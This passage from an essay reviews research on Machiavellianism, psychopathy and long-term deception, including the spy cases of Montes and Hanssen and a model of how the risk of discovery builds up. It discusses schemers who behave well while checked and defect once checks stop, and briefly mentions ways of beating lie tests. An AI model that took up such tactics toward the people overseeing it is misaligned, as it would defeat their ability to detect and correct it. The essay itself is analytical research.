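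People with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings for charisma and presentation, which included creativity, strategic thinking and communication. But they got worse ratings for responsibility and performance, which included teamwork, management skill and overall accomplishments. The companies saw these weaknesses despite their charm, but had still chosen to invest in these people. Lilienfeld and colleagues note that leaders seemed to be overrepresented among the highest scorers, though there were too few such people to test this statistically.

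The psychopathy scores and the company's ratings were less independent than they look. Babiak alone rated psychopathy, and he drew on conversations with each participant's bosses, colleagues and subordinates. A team's complaints about its manager could have both raised the manager's psychopathy score and lowered the company's ratings. The checklist also includes superficial charm, so its scores should correlate somewhat with charisma.

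When employers judge candidates with dark traits quickly, they see more of the charm than of the later trouble. Many employers use assessment centres, where observers rate candidates on short exercises that simulate parts of a job. Kennedy (2016) found in *The Dark Side of Getting Ahead* that the stronger candidates' dark traits were, the higher their ratings in these exercises, although very strong dark traits were a drawback on the job. Among candidates with strong dark traits, those who did best in the exercises had worse relationships at work.

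In another meta-analysis, *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) found that narcissists more often became leaders, possibly because they are more extraverted, but were no more effective than others. More narcissistic leaders rated themselves as more effective, but observers did not rate them higher.

Reputation may influence even expert opinion. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a study that estimated the fearless dominance of 42 American presidents from biographers' descriptions of their personalities. Presidents with higher estimates also had better ratings for leadership, communication and handling crises. But a biographer who knows that a president handled a crisis well may remember him as fearless for that reason.

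Observers' expectations may also explain why Landay and colleagues found a weak positive link between psychopathic tendencies and effectiveness among men but a negative one among women. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, see a double standard that rewards men and punishes women for the same behaviour. If they are right, part of the measured difference in effectiveness comes from the raters. The high-scoring men may also have been bolder than the high-scoring women, which would produce a similar pattern without any double standard.

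### Lost allies and retaliation

O'Boyle and colleagues use *social exchange theory* to explain why dark traits can harm a person's career. This is the idea that working relationships last because people trust each other to return favours and act fairly. A Machiavellian expects no repayment and so offers little extra help, a narcissist feels above the rules, and a psychopathic person doesn't care how colleagues feel. Colleagues eventually notice that the exchange is one-sided, and they may stop cooperating, give the person poor ratings, block a promotion or retaliate more directly.

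In an earlier study of United States senators, Ten Brinke and Keltner found that those who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy were less likely to attract co-sponsors for their bills, according to SPSP. Even a senator who plans well needs others' support to pass a law. Financial Advisor adds that psychopathic people are hard to work with, a problem in investing, where managers often need colleagues' ideas and specialists' help.

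Power can make mean leaders worse for their teams. PsyPost (2023) describes a study in which subordinates of powerful leaders tended to rate their teams as working less well if the leader was mean. Those teams may really have done worse, or the subordinates may have used the survey to get back at someone they couldn't safely criticise in person.

These findings fit Plato's claim about faction within a single person less well than his point about robbers who cheat each other. In Anderson and colleagues' second study, disagreeable people were clearly less helpful, but the link with lower competence was half as strong and could have been due to chance. The full sequence, in which broken trust leads to retaliation and then to poor results, is still mostly theory. Hedrih notes that Roth and Klehe had no data on trust or fairness to test it with.

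### When charm and intimidation pay

Charm should work best on people who haven't yet had to rely on the person using it, such as interviewers and senior managers who see that person only at meetings. Dolan (2024) describes research on how leaders with psychopathic tendencies win followers' trust by managing the emotions they show. These leaders did better by displaying emotions they didn't feel than by trying to make themselves feel them. Kennedy's results suggest that faking emotions well can get someone a job without helping them keep their colleagues' goodwill.

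Weak oversight may also help Machiavellians. Earlier research summarised by O'Boyle and colleagues found that they were relatively successful in their careers, but less so as workplaces became more structured. Clear rules and records make it harder to take credit for other people's work or to tell two bosses different stories. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace* describes Machiavellians as preferring jobs with plenty of freedom and little supervision. But O'Boyle and colleagues' own meta-analysis found that neither authority nor a culture of strong group loyalty changed the link between Machiavellianism and performance.

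Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people gained no more power if they changed jobs often, had joined their organisation recently or worked in a harsh and combative culture. Changing jobs often might still help charming manipulators, because they could start again among strangers before colleagues retaliate. Openly disagreeable people may make a poor first impression, so they aren't a good test of this. Hedrih reports that length of service, age and rank did change the effects of psychopathy in Roth and Klehe's meta-analysis.

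### Small averages and rare successes

Anderson and colleagues' second study offers some evidence that bad measures of success aren't the only reason dark traits seem useless. People's ratings of their own power within their department correlated at 0.67 with their co-workers' ratings and were no higher on average. The results held when the researchers left out self-ratings. People with dark traits may exaggerate their achievements, but that would make the traits look more useful than they are. However, participants chose which co-workers to nominate as raters, so an unpopular person could have picked the few who liked them.

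Small effects can also add up. If callous people had a 53% chance of winning each promotion and everyone else had a 47% chance, callous people would be about 1.8 times as likely to win five in a row. But disagreeable people had not pulled ahead after 14 years, which is long enough for much of that advantage to build up. Psychopathic fund managers lose 0.88 points a year, which adds up to about a sixth of the profit over a decade.

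Moderate levels of dark traits might help while high levels hurt, and a straight-line correlation would miss that benefit. Landay and colleagues found small curved relationships of this kind, and Landay and Harms suggest that leaders need enough boldness to make hard decisions. Anderson and colleagues tested for a curve and found none they could distinguish from chance. Even if the estimates from their first study are exactly right, disagreeableness adds less than 0.02 standard deviations of power at its best level, which is somewhat above average.

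Even if people with dark traits do no better on average, a few could still succeed spectacularly. Olumekor, Mohiuddin and Su (2023), in *Effective altruism and the dark side of entrepreneurship*, cite research in which narcissists' need for attention led to bold actions that brought either big wins or big losses. Suppose success follows a bell curve in two groups with the same average, but the standard deviation is 20% larger in one. People in the more variable group will be about 4.6 times as likely to reach a level that only one in 740 of the other group reaches. They will also be 4.6 times as likely to fail equally badly, though failures attract less attention. A correlation of zero between dark traits and success is compatible with this pattern, because it doesn't measure differences in spread.

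High ability might have a similar effect. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that highly intelligent Machiavellians may perform very well because they can foresee where a manipulation will lead, but they did not test this. They also point out that the better people are at manipulation, the less likely their colleagues are to notice it. Colleagues would then rate a skilled manipulator as an ordinary good co-worker. A questionnaire might also miss this person, because someone who hides their motives at work has good reason to hide them from an employer's psychologist.

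## Are Machiavellians patient strategists?

In theory, Machiavellianism fits the imagined schemer better than the other dark traits, because it combines callousness with patience and care for one's reputation. People who score high on Machiavellianism have about average intelligence and job performance, so any talent for scheming would have to come from patience and judgement. But they may not fit the theory's description.

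### Christie and Geis

The psychologist Richard Christie became interested in manipulators after the Second World War. He found plenty of research on the followers of political and religious extremists, but only psychiatric writing about the leaders. According to *Addiction and the Dark Triad of Personality*, Christie and his colleague Florence Geis thought a successful manipulator had to be mentally healthy, because manipulating people requires an accurate view of reality. Such a manipulator is nearly the opposite of Cleckley's psychopath, who keeps ruining his own life.

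Christie and Geis drew on Machiavelli's writings for a list of statements for people to agree or disagree with. The best-known version, the Mach-IV, has 20 statements. McGraw Hill's *Machiavellianism Scale* reprints some of them, including the advice to hide your real reasons unless it is useful to reveal them. High scorers also tend to reject the statement "Most people are basically good and kind". A cynic can therefore score high without being able to stick to a plan.

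In 1970 Christie and Geis published a book of 38 studies. In its best-known bargaining experiment, any two of three people could take some cash if they agreed how to split it, leaving the third with nothing. Each group had one person with a high Machiavellianism score, one with a middling score and one with a low score. The high scorers won the most.

No split in this game is stable. Whatever two players agree on, one of them gets half or less, so the player left out can offer that person slightly more and still profit. The new pair is just as easy to break up. The winner is therefore whoever is best at persuading others, holding a deal together and choosing when to switch sides.

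Christie and Geis concluded that high scorers had an advantage only when they dealt with people face to face, they had room to improvise, and the situation stirred up emotions that distracted the other players. High scorers stayed detached while others became caught up in what seemed fair or friendly. Their success therefore depended partly on their opponents' feelings, and it came within minutes. This is good evidence that high scorers can stay calm, but it gives little indication of whether they could pursue a plan for years.

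### Money games

High scorers are choosy about whom they exploit. Kashy and DePaulo, who studied everyday lying, describe them as "scheming but not stupid" because they leave alone people who might retaliate. In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) scanned people's brains while testing how they respond to a threat of punishment. In the game, as described in Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment*, each of 23 male students had 100 units of money to share with an anonymous partner. In some rounds the partner had to accept whatever he got. In others he could respond to a stingy offer by taking away some or all of the student's money.

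The most Machiavellian students gave little or nothing when their partner was powerless, and just enough to avoid retaliation when the partner could punish them. Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher, said they had "a fine sense of when punishment is in the air". Machiavellianism scores also correlated with activity in a brain region that responds to threats. But with only 23 people, a correlation must be above about 0.41 to be distinguishable from chance.

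High scorers also consider whether they will meet a partner again. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Machiavelli as a poker mate* (Palomaki et al., 2016) cites a 1992 study in which high scorers accepted unfair offers more often than low scorers when they played only once, but resisted exploitation when they played repeatedly.

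Both choices make sense for someone who cares only about money. In a single game, 20 units out of 100 are better than nothing. In a repeated game, refusing costs 20 units now, but if refusing raises later offers to 40, the player breaks even after one more round and profits from then on. High scorers seem willing to give up a small gain now for a larger one later, which is a small example of the restraint a schemer needs.

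Machiavellians are less inclined to return favours. When 80 university students played a trust game for real money, those who scored high on Machiavellianism trusted their partners with as much money as low scorers did, but were less likely to repay a partner who had trusted them. Business Insider India describes a similar game in which high scorers earned more than others. When a partner treated them fairly, the high scorers showed more activity in brain areas associated with suppressing emotion and judging cooperation. They may have been holding back an urge to reciprocate, but these areas have many other functions.

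Palomaki et al. warn that such games are too simple to capture real-life behaviour. The games also last only about an hour, and the experimenter tells players exactly when punishment is possible, whereas an embezzler has to guess when the auditors will come.

### Cheating under threat

In *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad*, Jones and Paulhus (2017) tested whether Machiavellians hold back when cheating becomes risky. They offered 292 online workers a small bonus for correctly guessing an on-screen coin toss. They told the workers that a software glitch let them toss again, but asked them to toss only once to be fair. The program made everyone lose the first two tosses and win the third, so workers could get the bonus only by cheating, and about 13% did.

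Jones and Paulhus repeated this with 441 workers and warned some of them about random checks. Anyone caught tossing twice would have their work rejected, which can make it harder to find jobs on the site. In another experiment, 254 people tried to pick the winning door out of three, five times in a row, and later reported how often they had won. The program let everyone win exactly once, but 8% claimed more. These are the correlations between each trait and cheating:

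| Situation | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss without a warning, first experiment | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Coin toss without a warning, second experiment | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Coin toss with a warning, second experiment | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| False report of winnings | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Machiavellians apparently cheated when it was safe and stopped when it was not, while psychopathic people risked their reputations for 25 cents. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is fragile. Only about 60 people cheated in the second experiment. If the two groups were of equal size, the fall from 0.21 to 0.05 is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. An analysis that included all three dark traits was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the gap between 0.05 and 0.15 was not significant (p = 0.08). Even at face value, the result shows that Machiavellians under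 threat behaved about as honestly as other people, not that they had unusual self-control.

Their restraint may also take effort. Jones and Paulhus had 501 people watch a short interview in a foreign language and told some of them to ignore the English subtitles, a task meant to drain self-control. Machiavellianism was then more strongly linked to cheating in that group. Jones and Paulhus infer that Machiavellians are tempted to cheat and have to override the temptation, so they give in when they are tired. But they acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether such tasks have reliable effects. In this experiment, ignoring the subtitles did not reliably increase cheating overall.

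### A separate trait or psychopathy under another name?

In *Personality Correlates of Machiavellianism*, Skinner (1988) noted that earlier researchers had not found the link they expected between Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Skinner found that people who scored high on Machiavellianism were also more psychopathic. By the late 1990s, some psychologists suspected that the two were a single trait, which personality researchers called Machiavellianism and clinicians called psychopathy.

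In *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism* (2017), Miller, Lynam and colleagues gave questionnaires to 393 online participants and 341 students, and compared the results with other measures, including descriptions by people who knew the participants. Machiavellianism and psychopathy had almost identical links with personality, childhood adversity and psychological problems, and both were associated with poor impulse control. The researchers then asked 36 experts to describe a typical Machiavellian. People who scored high on the Machiavellianism questionnaires did not match that description, because they tended to be impulsive.

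Vize et al. found the same overlap in a meta-analysis, and suggest that most research on Machiavellianism is about secondary psychopathy, the impulsive kind. Skinner had linked Machiavellianism more closely to primary psychopathy, the colder kind. If Vize and colleagues are right, the Machiavellian employees and fund managers in earlier studies were not especially patient, and we can learn little from their records about how a patient schemer would do.

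The overlap may be larger than it looks. In the experiments by Jones and Paulhus, scores on the two traits correlated at between 0.50 and 0.59. But questionnaires measure imprecisely, which weakens any correlation between them. A standard correction is

corrected r = r / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

In the coin-toss experiment with the warning, the traits had a correlation of 0.58. Correcting for the reliabilities of the two measures (0.82 and 0.79) raises it to about 0.72, which would mean that the traits share about half of their variance (0.72 squared). *Measuring the dark triad* cites an analysis of several questionnaires in which they shared nearly 80%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.89.

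Jones and Paulhus tried to separate Machiavellianism from psychopathy when they wrote the questionnaire used in most of these experiments. They dropped four Machiavellianism items that also measured psychopathy. One of the remaining Machiavellianism items is about waiting for the right time to take revenge, while a psychopathy item says that revenge should be quick. People who agreed with the Machiavellianism items still tended to agree with the psychopathy items.

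### Are Machiavellians impulsive?

In an earlier study, *The role of impulsivity in the Dark Triad of personality* (2011), Jones and Paulhus examined two kinds of impulsivity in 142 students and 329 other adults. As the psychologist Kaufman explains, functional impulsivity is being adventurous and able to decide quickly, whereas dysfunctional impulsivity is being disorganised, distractible and prone to careless decisions. Jones and Paulhus argue that Machiavellians are strategic rather than impulsive once the overlap with psychopathy is removed.

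Much of the dispute is about whether to take it out. Suppose that impulsivity correlates at 0.25 with Machiavellianism and at 0.50 with psychopathy, and that the two traits correlate at 0.50 with each other. The link between Machiavellianism and impulsivity with psychopathy held constant is then proportional to

0.25 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0

Whether Machiavellians appear impulsive depends on whether the analysis holds psychopathy constant. The typical high scorer on Machiavellianism is more impulsive than average, but among people with the same level of psychopathy, Machiavellianism is unrelated to impulsivity. Both results can come from the same data. The second is more useful for finding out whether patient, callous people exist, as long as the sample includes enough of them. But *A Critical Appraisal of the Dark-Triad Literature and Suggestions for Moving Forward* warns that results from this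 kind of analysis are hard to interpret. If the Machiavellianism and psychopathy questionnaires measure almost the same thing, what remains after holding one constant may be mostly noise.

Evidence on drug use weakly supports the idea that Machiavellians control themselves. *Addiction and the Dark Triad of Personality* reports no significant link between Machiavellianism and overall substance use, although cocaine users score higher on the trait and there are few studies.

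### Scales that measure planning

Dahling et al. (2009) developed an early replacement for the Mach-IV, covering distrust, amoral manipulation and the desire for control and status. It predicted job satisfaction and misconduct at work, but it still has no separate score for planning.

*Climbing the Dark Ladder* explains that the 52 items of the Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory measure antagonism, agency (confidence and drive) and planfulness. One planfulness item reads "I like to carefully consider the consequences before I make a decision". This profile is much closer to the schemer the theory describes, and researchers can now check whether antagonistic people plan well instead of assuming they do.

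The total score, however, averages all the items, which brings back some of the old ambiguity. If the three parts counted equally, someone who scored 5 out of 5 on agency and planfulness but 2 on antagonism would have the same total as someone who scored 4 on all three. The first might be a considerate head teacher and the second a careful fraudster. Researchers need the separate scores to tell whether callousness and patience occur together.

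### Rare or missed?

In Persson and Lilienfeld's survey, meanness and disinhibition correlated at 0.58, which gives a rough idea of how rare it is to be both callous and self-controlled. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 11% of the meanest tenth of adults, or roughly one adult in 90 overall, have better impulse control than average. Only about one adult in 3,000 would be in both the meanest tenth and the most self-controlled tenth, compared with one in 100 if the traits were unrelated. That would still be more than 60,000 people in a country with 200 million adults.

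These figures depend on people answering honestly. If patient, callous people hide their motives, they will score as kind and self-controlled. Meanness and impulsivity would then look more closely linked than they are, and patient schemers would look rarer than they are.

*Is Machiavellianism Dead or Dormant?* argues that researchers miss Machiavellians by asking how often they misbehave instead of when. Psychopathy predicts most antisocial behaviour better than Machiavellianism does, so many researchers treat Machiavellianism as redundant. But people who misbehave only when it benefits them will have fairly clean records. Paulhus's laboratory at the University of British Columbia similarly describes Machiavellians as so self-controlled that they rarely do anything openly antisocial.

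This argument could become as hard to refute as Socrates's reply about half-corrupted villains if researchers count both good and bad behaviour as signs of Machiavellianism. But it does make one testable prediction, that the risk of punishment should change Machiavellians' behaviour more than psychopathic people's. The support so far comes mainly from small money games and the coin-toss experiment.

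Colleagues miss some Machiavellians. *Political Skill Camouflages Machiavellianism* reports two studies with 1,438 participants in which skill at handling people at work masked Machiavellianism. But the researchers could discover this only because they had measured the participants' Machiavellianism, so the finding isn't evidence that questionnaires miss such people too.

The first coin-toss experiment hints that they might. The correlation of 0.18 implies that roughly a third of the cheats had below-average Machiavellianism scores. Some may have been hiding their cynicism, but others were probably ordinary people who gave in to a small temptation.

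To test whether workplace studies miss patient Machiavellians, researchers could compare people's answers when they are anonymous with their answers when an employer will see them. If some people's callousness scores drop sharply in the second case, and most of these people have good self-control, then workplace studies are missing the patient ones. Researchers could also follow people for years after they fill in a questionnaire and see who turns up in fraud cases, though they would miss anyone who was never caught.

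An experiment could test this without questionnaires by having participants handle small sums every week for several months under random checks, and then a much larger sum with no checks. An impulsive thief would steal early, while a patient one would wait for the large sum. But an otherwise honest person might also steal the large sum because it was unusually tempting. To distinguish this person from the patient thief, the researchers could tell half the participants at the start that the checks would stop. This would give a schemer a reason to be especially careful until the checks ended, but honest people would have no reason to change their behavior.

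## What does it cost a person to deceive others for years?

A patient thief has to hide the plan until the big opportunity arrives. If hiding it takes great effort, or slowly wears the thief down, the plan may fail before then. Psychologists can time a single lie to the millisecond, but they know less about the strain of keeping a secret. What they know about deception that lasts many years comes mainly from the histories of people who eventually failed.

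### The effort of a single lie

*Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, pooled 114 studies in which 3,307 people answered questions on a computer, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. In one common version, each question appears in one of two colours, and people have to lie when they see one of them. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths on average. After correction for weak results that probably went unpublished, the difference implies that about 85% of people are slower when they lie, if the differences follow a bell curve.

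A liar usually has to recall the truth, stop it from slipping out, and say something else that fits what the listener already knows. Someone who mixes lies with truths also has to keep switching between them. In one experiment that Suchotzki and colleagues describe, people chose their answers by moving a games controller. When they lied, their arms tended to start moving towards the true answer before turning to the false one.

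Lying therefore seems to depend on executive function, which is clearly impaired in impulsive people but barely or not at all in callous people. If so, callousness alone should not make lying harder.

The delay is about a tenth of a second per lie, so someone who told 200 such lies in a day would lose only 23 seconds. But participants in these experiments mostly give quick responses, such as yes or no, and inventing an alibi takes much longer.

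Lying might also use up mental capacity that a person needs for other work. If so, an extra task should slow people's lies more than their truthful answers. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues) combined 21 studies with 792 people and found no evidence that it does. A full test would also measure whether the other work suffers.

The delay is very small in ordinary conversation. Suchotzki and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses of interviews that found average differences of only 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites another that found 0.18. At 0.18, a randomly chosen lie has about a 55% chance of starting after a longer pause than a randomly chosen truth. Some of the interview studies may have missed part of the effect because they relied on stopwatches and a handful of answers, but a listener would also fail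 to notice that part.

People can also disguise the delay. In 17 studies, researchers told participants how a timed lie test worked or how to beat it, and the average difference in response time between lies and truths was then too small to distinguish from zero. One trick is to slow down when telling the truth. The liar then answers everything slowly, which hides the extra time that lying takes but doesn't remove it.

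### Does lying get easier?

Frequent lying may make deception easier mainly by sparing people the effort of switching between lies and truths. Earlier experiments seemed to show that practice makes lying itself easier, since people who lied on most questions slowed down less when they lied, but those people also switched less. *When deception becomes easy* controlled for the effort of switching and compared people who lied often, people who mostly told the truth, and a control group. Lies took 80 milliseconds longer than truths overall, and the gap was about the same in all three groups.

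Motivation also appears to help, since Suchotzki and colleagues found that lying slowed people less in studies that urged them to lie convincingly. However, none of the 114 studies they analysed found that lying was reliably faster than telling the truth, even though some involved practised lies. People who repeat the same cover story for years get far more practice than laboratory participants, so lying may slow them even less.

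Lying may also start to feel less bad. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* summarises a brain-scanning experiment in which Garrett and colleagues tested this. Participants estimated how much money was in jars of pennies, and in some rounds they could profit by giving a false estimate. Their self-serving dishonesty grew from round to round, while activity fell in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. A larger fall predicted a larger increase in dishonesty in the next round.

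*Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis covering 87,771 decisions in games where groups could lie for profit, also found that lying increased as the games went on. This isn't a replication of Garrett's experiment, because people in groups lie more when their partners do. Players may also learn that nobody punishes them. The evidence that lying increases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increases because emotional reactions fade.

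Feeling less distress makes deception easier to bear. But if lies do grow, they become easier to catch, so a schemer needs to feel calm without becoming greedier.

### Secrets when nobody is asking

A secret can last for years without anyone asking about it. Slepian (2022) estimates that about 97% of people have at least one secret and that the average person has as many as 13. Psychologists used to study secrecy mainly as the act of holding something back in conversation.

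*The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) reports ten studies of what people keep secret and how it affects them. People's minds wandered to their secrets about twice as often as they had to hide them, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. The more often people thought about a secret, the more harm they said it had done to their lives, but how often they had to hide it was unrelated to the harm they reported.

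Serious secrets may both come to mind more often and do more damage, so these findings don't prove that thinking about a secret causes the harm. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* provides better evidence about timing. It followed 240 people for two weeks and another 207 for one week. When a secret came to mind unprompted, people felt worse at the time, and those in the one-week study still felt worse about two hours later. Deliberately thinking about a secret was not linked to feeling worse. A schemer who deliberately reviews a plan may therefore suffer less than someone who keeps remembering an affair unprompted.

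In four studies of 1,000 people with more than 6,000 secrets, Slepian, Kirby and Kalokerinos (2020) found that people who were ashamed of a secret thought about it more often, while those who felt guilty about it thought about it less. Callous people presumably feel little shame, and people who believe their secret serves a good cause may also feel little. Both groups might find a secret easier to live with than most people do, but this is a guess until researchers compare them with others whose secrets are equally serious.

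It's less clear whether secrets make people worse at their work. McDonald, Salerno and colleagues (2020) accept that hiding something during a conversation is tiring, and cite experiments by Critcher and Ferguson (2014). In these, people who had to avoid revealing their sexual orientation during an interview did worse afterwards on tests of reasoning and self-control than people who could speak freely.

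Critcher and Ferguson explain their results by proposing that monitoring one's words uses up a limited store of willpower. Jones and Paulhus relied on the same disputed idea in their experiment with subtitles. When many laboratories jointly repeated standard experiments on depleted willpower, they found little or no effect. The concealment experiments also measured performance after a single tense interview, whereas a double agent must perform well during the deception, usually among colleagues who have no reason to ask about it.

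Unwanted thoughts about a secret could harm someone's work more, because they interrupt the person's concentration. Slepian (2024) notes that even a secret that takes no effort to keep can be a burden. But most of this research relies on people's reports of how they feel, and people can feel miserable and still work well.

### Believing one's own story

People can avoid the effort of lying by believing the lie. In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a false story doesn't have to hold back the truth and has no reason to look nervous. If others discover the story is false, they may also punish the person less severely for an honest mistake than for a lie.

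Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this idea in experiments published in 2019. People took a difficult mental test, and half of them learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, this half privately became more overconfident about their results than the other half. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident by chance, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

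Self-deception doesn't seem to explain why some people lie better than others, though. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* found that skilled liars didn't have darker personalities and weren't more prone to deceiving themselves. It suggests that good liars control how long they hesitate, which listeners use as a clue to lying. Skilled liars were also better at spotting other people's lies.

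People with a secret plan also can't deceive themselves about the plan itself and still carry it out. A job applicant can believe an exaggerated account of their own talents and still pursue the job, but an embezzler who sincerely came to believe that they were an honest treasurer would stop stealing. To keep stealing, the embezzler has to remember the plan and deceive themselves about something else, such as how much harm it does.

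### Undercover officers and spies

Undercover police officers have to hide who they are as well as what they want. The British officer Mark Kennedy lived among environmental activists for years under a false name, until his partner found a passport in his real one. Self-control would not have protected him from that discovery. Brookings' *Inside the Mind of the Spy*, an opinion piece about intelligence agents, says that people who lead double lives can feel lonely and detached, and may still feel that way after the assignment ends. Undercover officers at least have an employer who knows the truth and can pull them out.

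Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, used her real name and told the truth about most of her life. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) recounts that Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice. She was angry about American support for the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The next year she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, and spied there until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

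Her methods required few outright lies. She decided early on never to take classified documents out of the building, so the guards who searched bags had nothing to find. She memorised what she read and typed it up at home. She searched the agency's computers only for subjects her job gave her a reason to look up. She found the first years hardest, because she had to stop voicing the political opinions she had argued for as a student.

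Montes did her job extremely well by her employer's measures, earning repeated promotions, excellent ratings and one of the highest awards in American intelligence. The more she learned about Cuba as an analyst, the more useful she was as a spy. The journalist Popkin (2013) writes that her inside knowledge of Cuba also helps explain her reputation as an analyst.

Her good ratings reflected her skill and hard work, not whether she served her employer well. Popkin reports that she often softened American policy towards Cuba and helped draft a Pentagon report that described Cuba's capacity to harm the United States as limited. Some analysts and managers at other agencies thought less highly of her than her supervisors did.

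Montes suffered much more in her personal life. She lived alone, avoided office parties and told investigators that she couldn't share her life with anyone while leading a double life. After the FBI broke up a Cuban spy ring in Florida in 1998, her Cuban contacts stopped communicating with her for months. According to Popkin, she had crying spells, panic attacks and insomnia, and began taking antidepressants. At times she ate only boiled potatoes.

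Her career continued to advance as she briefed the military's most senior officers on Cuba and, in 2000, won a prestigious research fellowship. Someone can apparently suffer badly from a double life and still do work that impresses their supervisors, at least for a few years. Psychologists working with the CIA blamed her condition on isolation, lies and fear of capture. But her condition was worst after she lost contact with the only people who knew her secret, so loneliness may have hurt her more than the effort of hiding it.

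She had begun spying to help Nicaragua's government, but Nicaraguans voted it out in 1990. That made her original goal pointless, but she still opposed American policy in the region. She kept passing secrets to the Cubans and looked for a way to work on Cuba instead, which she found in 1993. A week before her arrest she noticed people following her, but she didn't flee because she felt she couldn't abandon those she was helping.

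Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, was much less consistent. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003) divides his spying into three periods: 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991, and 1999 to 2001. He first stopped after his wife found him reading a message from Soviet military intelligence. He said he stopped again in 1991 out of guilt, but the investigators were sceptical because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew of a new hunt for spies. He started again in 1999, when he was in financial trouble and wanted the money and the excitement. He spied for about nine of the 21 years between his first approach to the Soviets and his arrest.

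Hanssen took great risks. He put much of his payment for spying into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1993 he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage and told him he was an FBI agent who had spied for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The officer refused his package, and the Russians complained to the American government. The FBI investigated the incident but didn't identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation on the bureau's computers.

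Investigators describe him as a mediocre agent with strong technical skills who got on badly with colleagues, though his evaluations were generally average or favourable. They don't blame his poor performance on the spying. His work left him plenty of time for espionage. During six years at the State Department, his duties took no more than a few hours a day and nobody evaluated him. The FBI never gave him a lie detector test and reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. The review concludes that he escaped detection for so long because of the bureau's poor security, not because he was especially clever.

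Montes passed a lie detector test in 1994. Cuban agents had taught her to beat it by tensing certain muscles, but Popkin says nobody knows whether the technique worked.

In both cases, someone had reported suspicions years before the arrest. Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, reported in 1990 that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. A supervisor dismissed his concerns. In 1996, one of Montes's colleagues became suspicious, partly because Montes had left work early during the crisis after Cuba shot down civilian aircraft. A DIA investigator interviewed Montes seven months later and couldn't substantiate the suspicions.

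The FBI caught both spies because of outside information, not because their work got worse. In late 2000, it received information identifying Hanssen. In Montes's case, it had already spent two years looking for an unknown Cuban spy. According to SpyTalk's *The Perfect Spy Was a Cuban Agent*, the search narrowed when a DIA officer realised that one of the clues referred to the agency's own database. Popkin writes that the investigator who had interviewed Montes in 1996 then compared the clues with staff records, found more than a hundred possible matches, and came to her name after checking about 20.

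When FBI agents confronted Montes, they told her that their information came from a senior Cuban intelligence official. Unlike an embezzler who works alone, a spy depends on people in another government to keep the secret, and any of them may reveal it.

Neither case directly tests whether callous people can keep up a long deception. Montes acted out of moral conviction, so her case shows that a capable person can keep misaligned aims for years, but not whether callousness would make this easier or harder. Hanssen comes closer, since investigators thought he lacked ordinary moral restraints. But he also had low self-esteem and a lifelong fascination with spying, which may explain his recklessness better.

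### How the risk adds up

A small risk of exposure becomes a large one if a person runs it often enough. Suppose that the chance of discovery is p each month and that each month's risk is independent of the others. To stay hidden for n months, a deceiver has to escape discovery every time, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of discovery within n months = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% monthly risk, the chance of discovery within five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Small changes in the monthly risk make a great difference:

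| Monthly risk | Discovery within 1 year | Discovery within 5 years | Discovery within 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 26% | 62% |
| 2% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| 5% | 46% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Montes lasted about 16 years before she was caught. If spies faced a 2% risk of being caught each month, only about one in 48 would last that long. To have an even chance of lasting 16 years, a spy would need to keep the monthly risk to about 0.36%.

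Accomplices make the risk of discovery grow faster. If five conspirators each have an independent 2% chance of giving the plot away every month, the chance of discovery reaches 70% after one year. Long pauses like Hanssen's reduce the risk from new thefts and meetings, but they protect less against old evidence, since a file in Moscow could expose a spy who had done nothing for years.

The monthly risk of being caught also differs between deceivers. Suppose half of spies are careless and face a risk of 3.5% a month, while the other half are careful and face 0.5%. The average risk at the start is still 2%, but investigators would catch only about 57% of the spies within five years, instead of the 70% they would catch if every spy faced a 2% risk. About 77% of the captured spies would be careless, and about 86% of those still hidden would be careful. Anyone who studied only the captured spies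 would conclude that most spies are careless, even though only half are.

Counterintelligence officials suspect that something like this happens. One told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "we only really catch the dumb spies", and that catching Montes had been luck.

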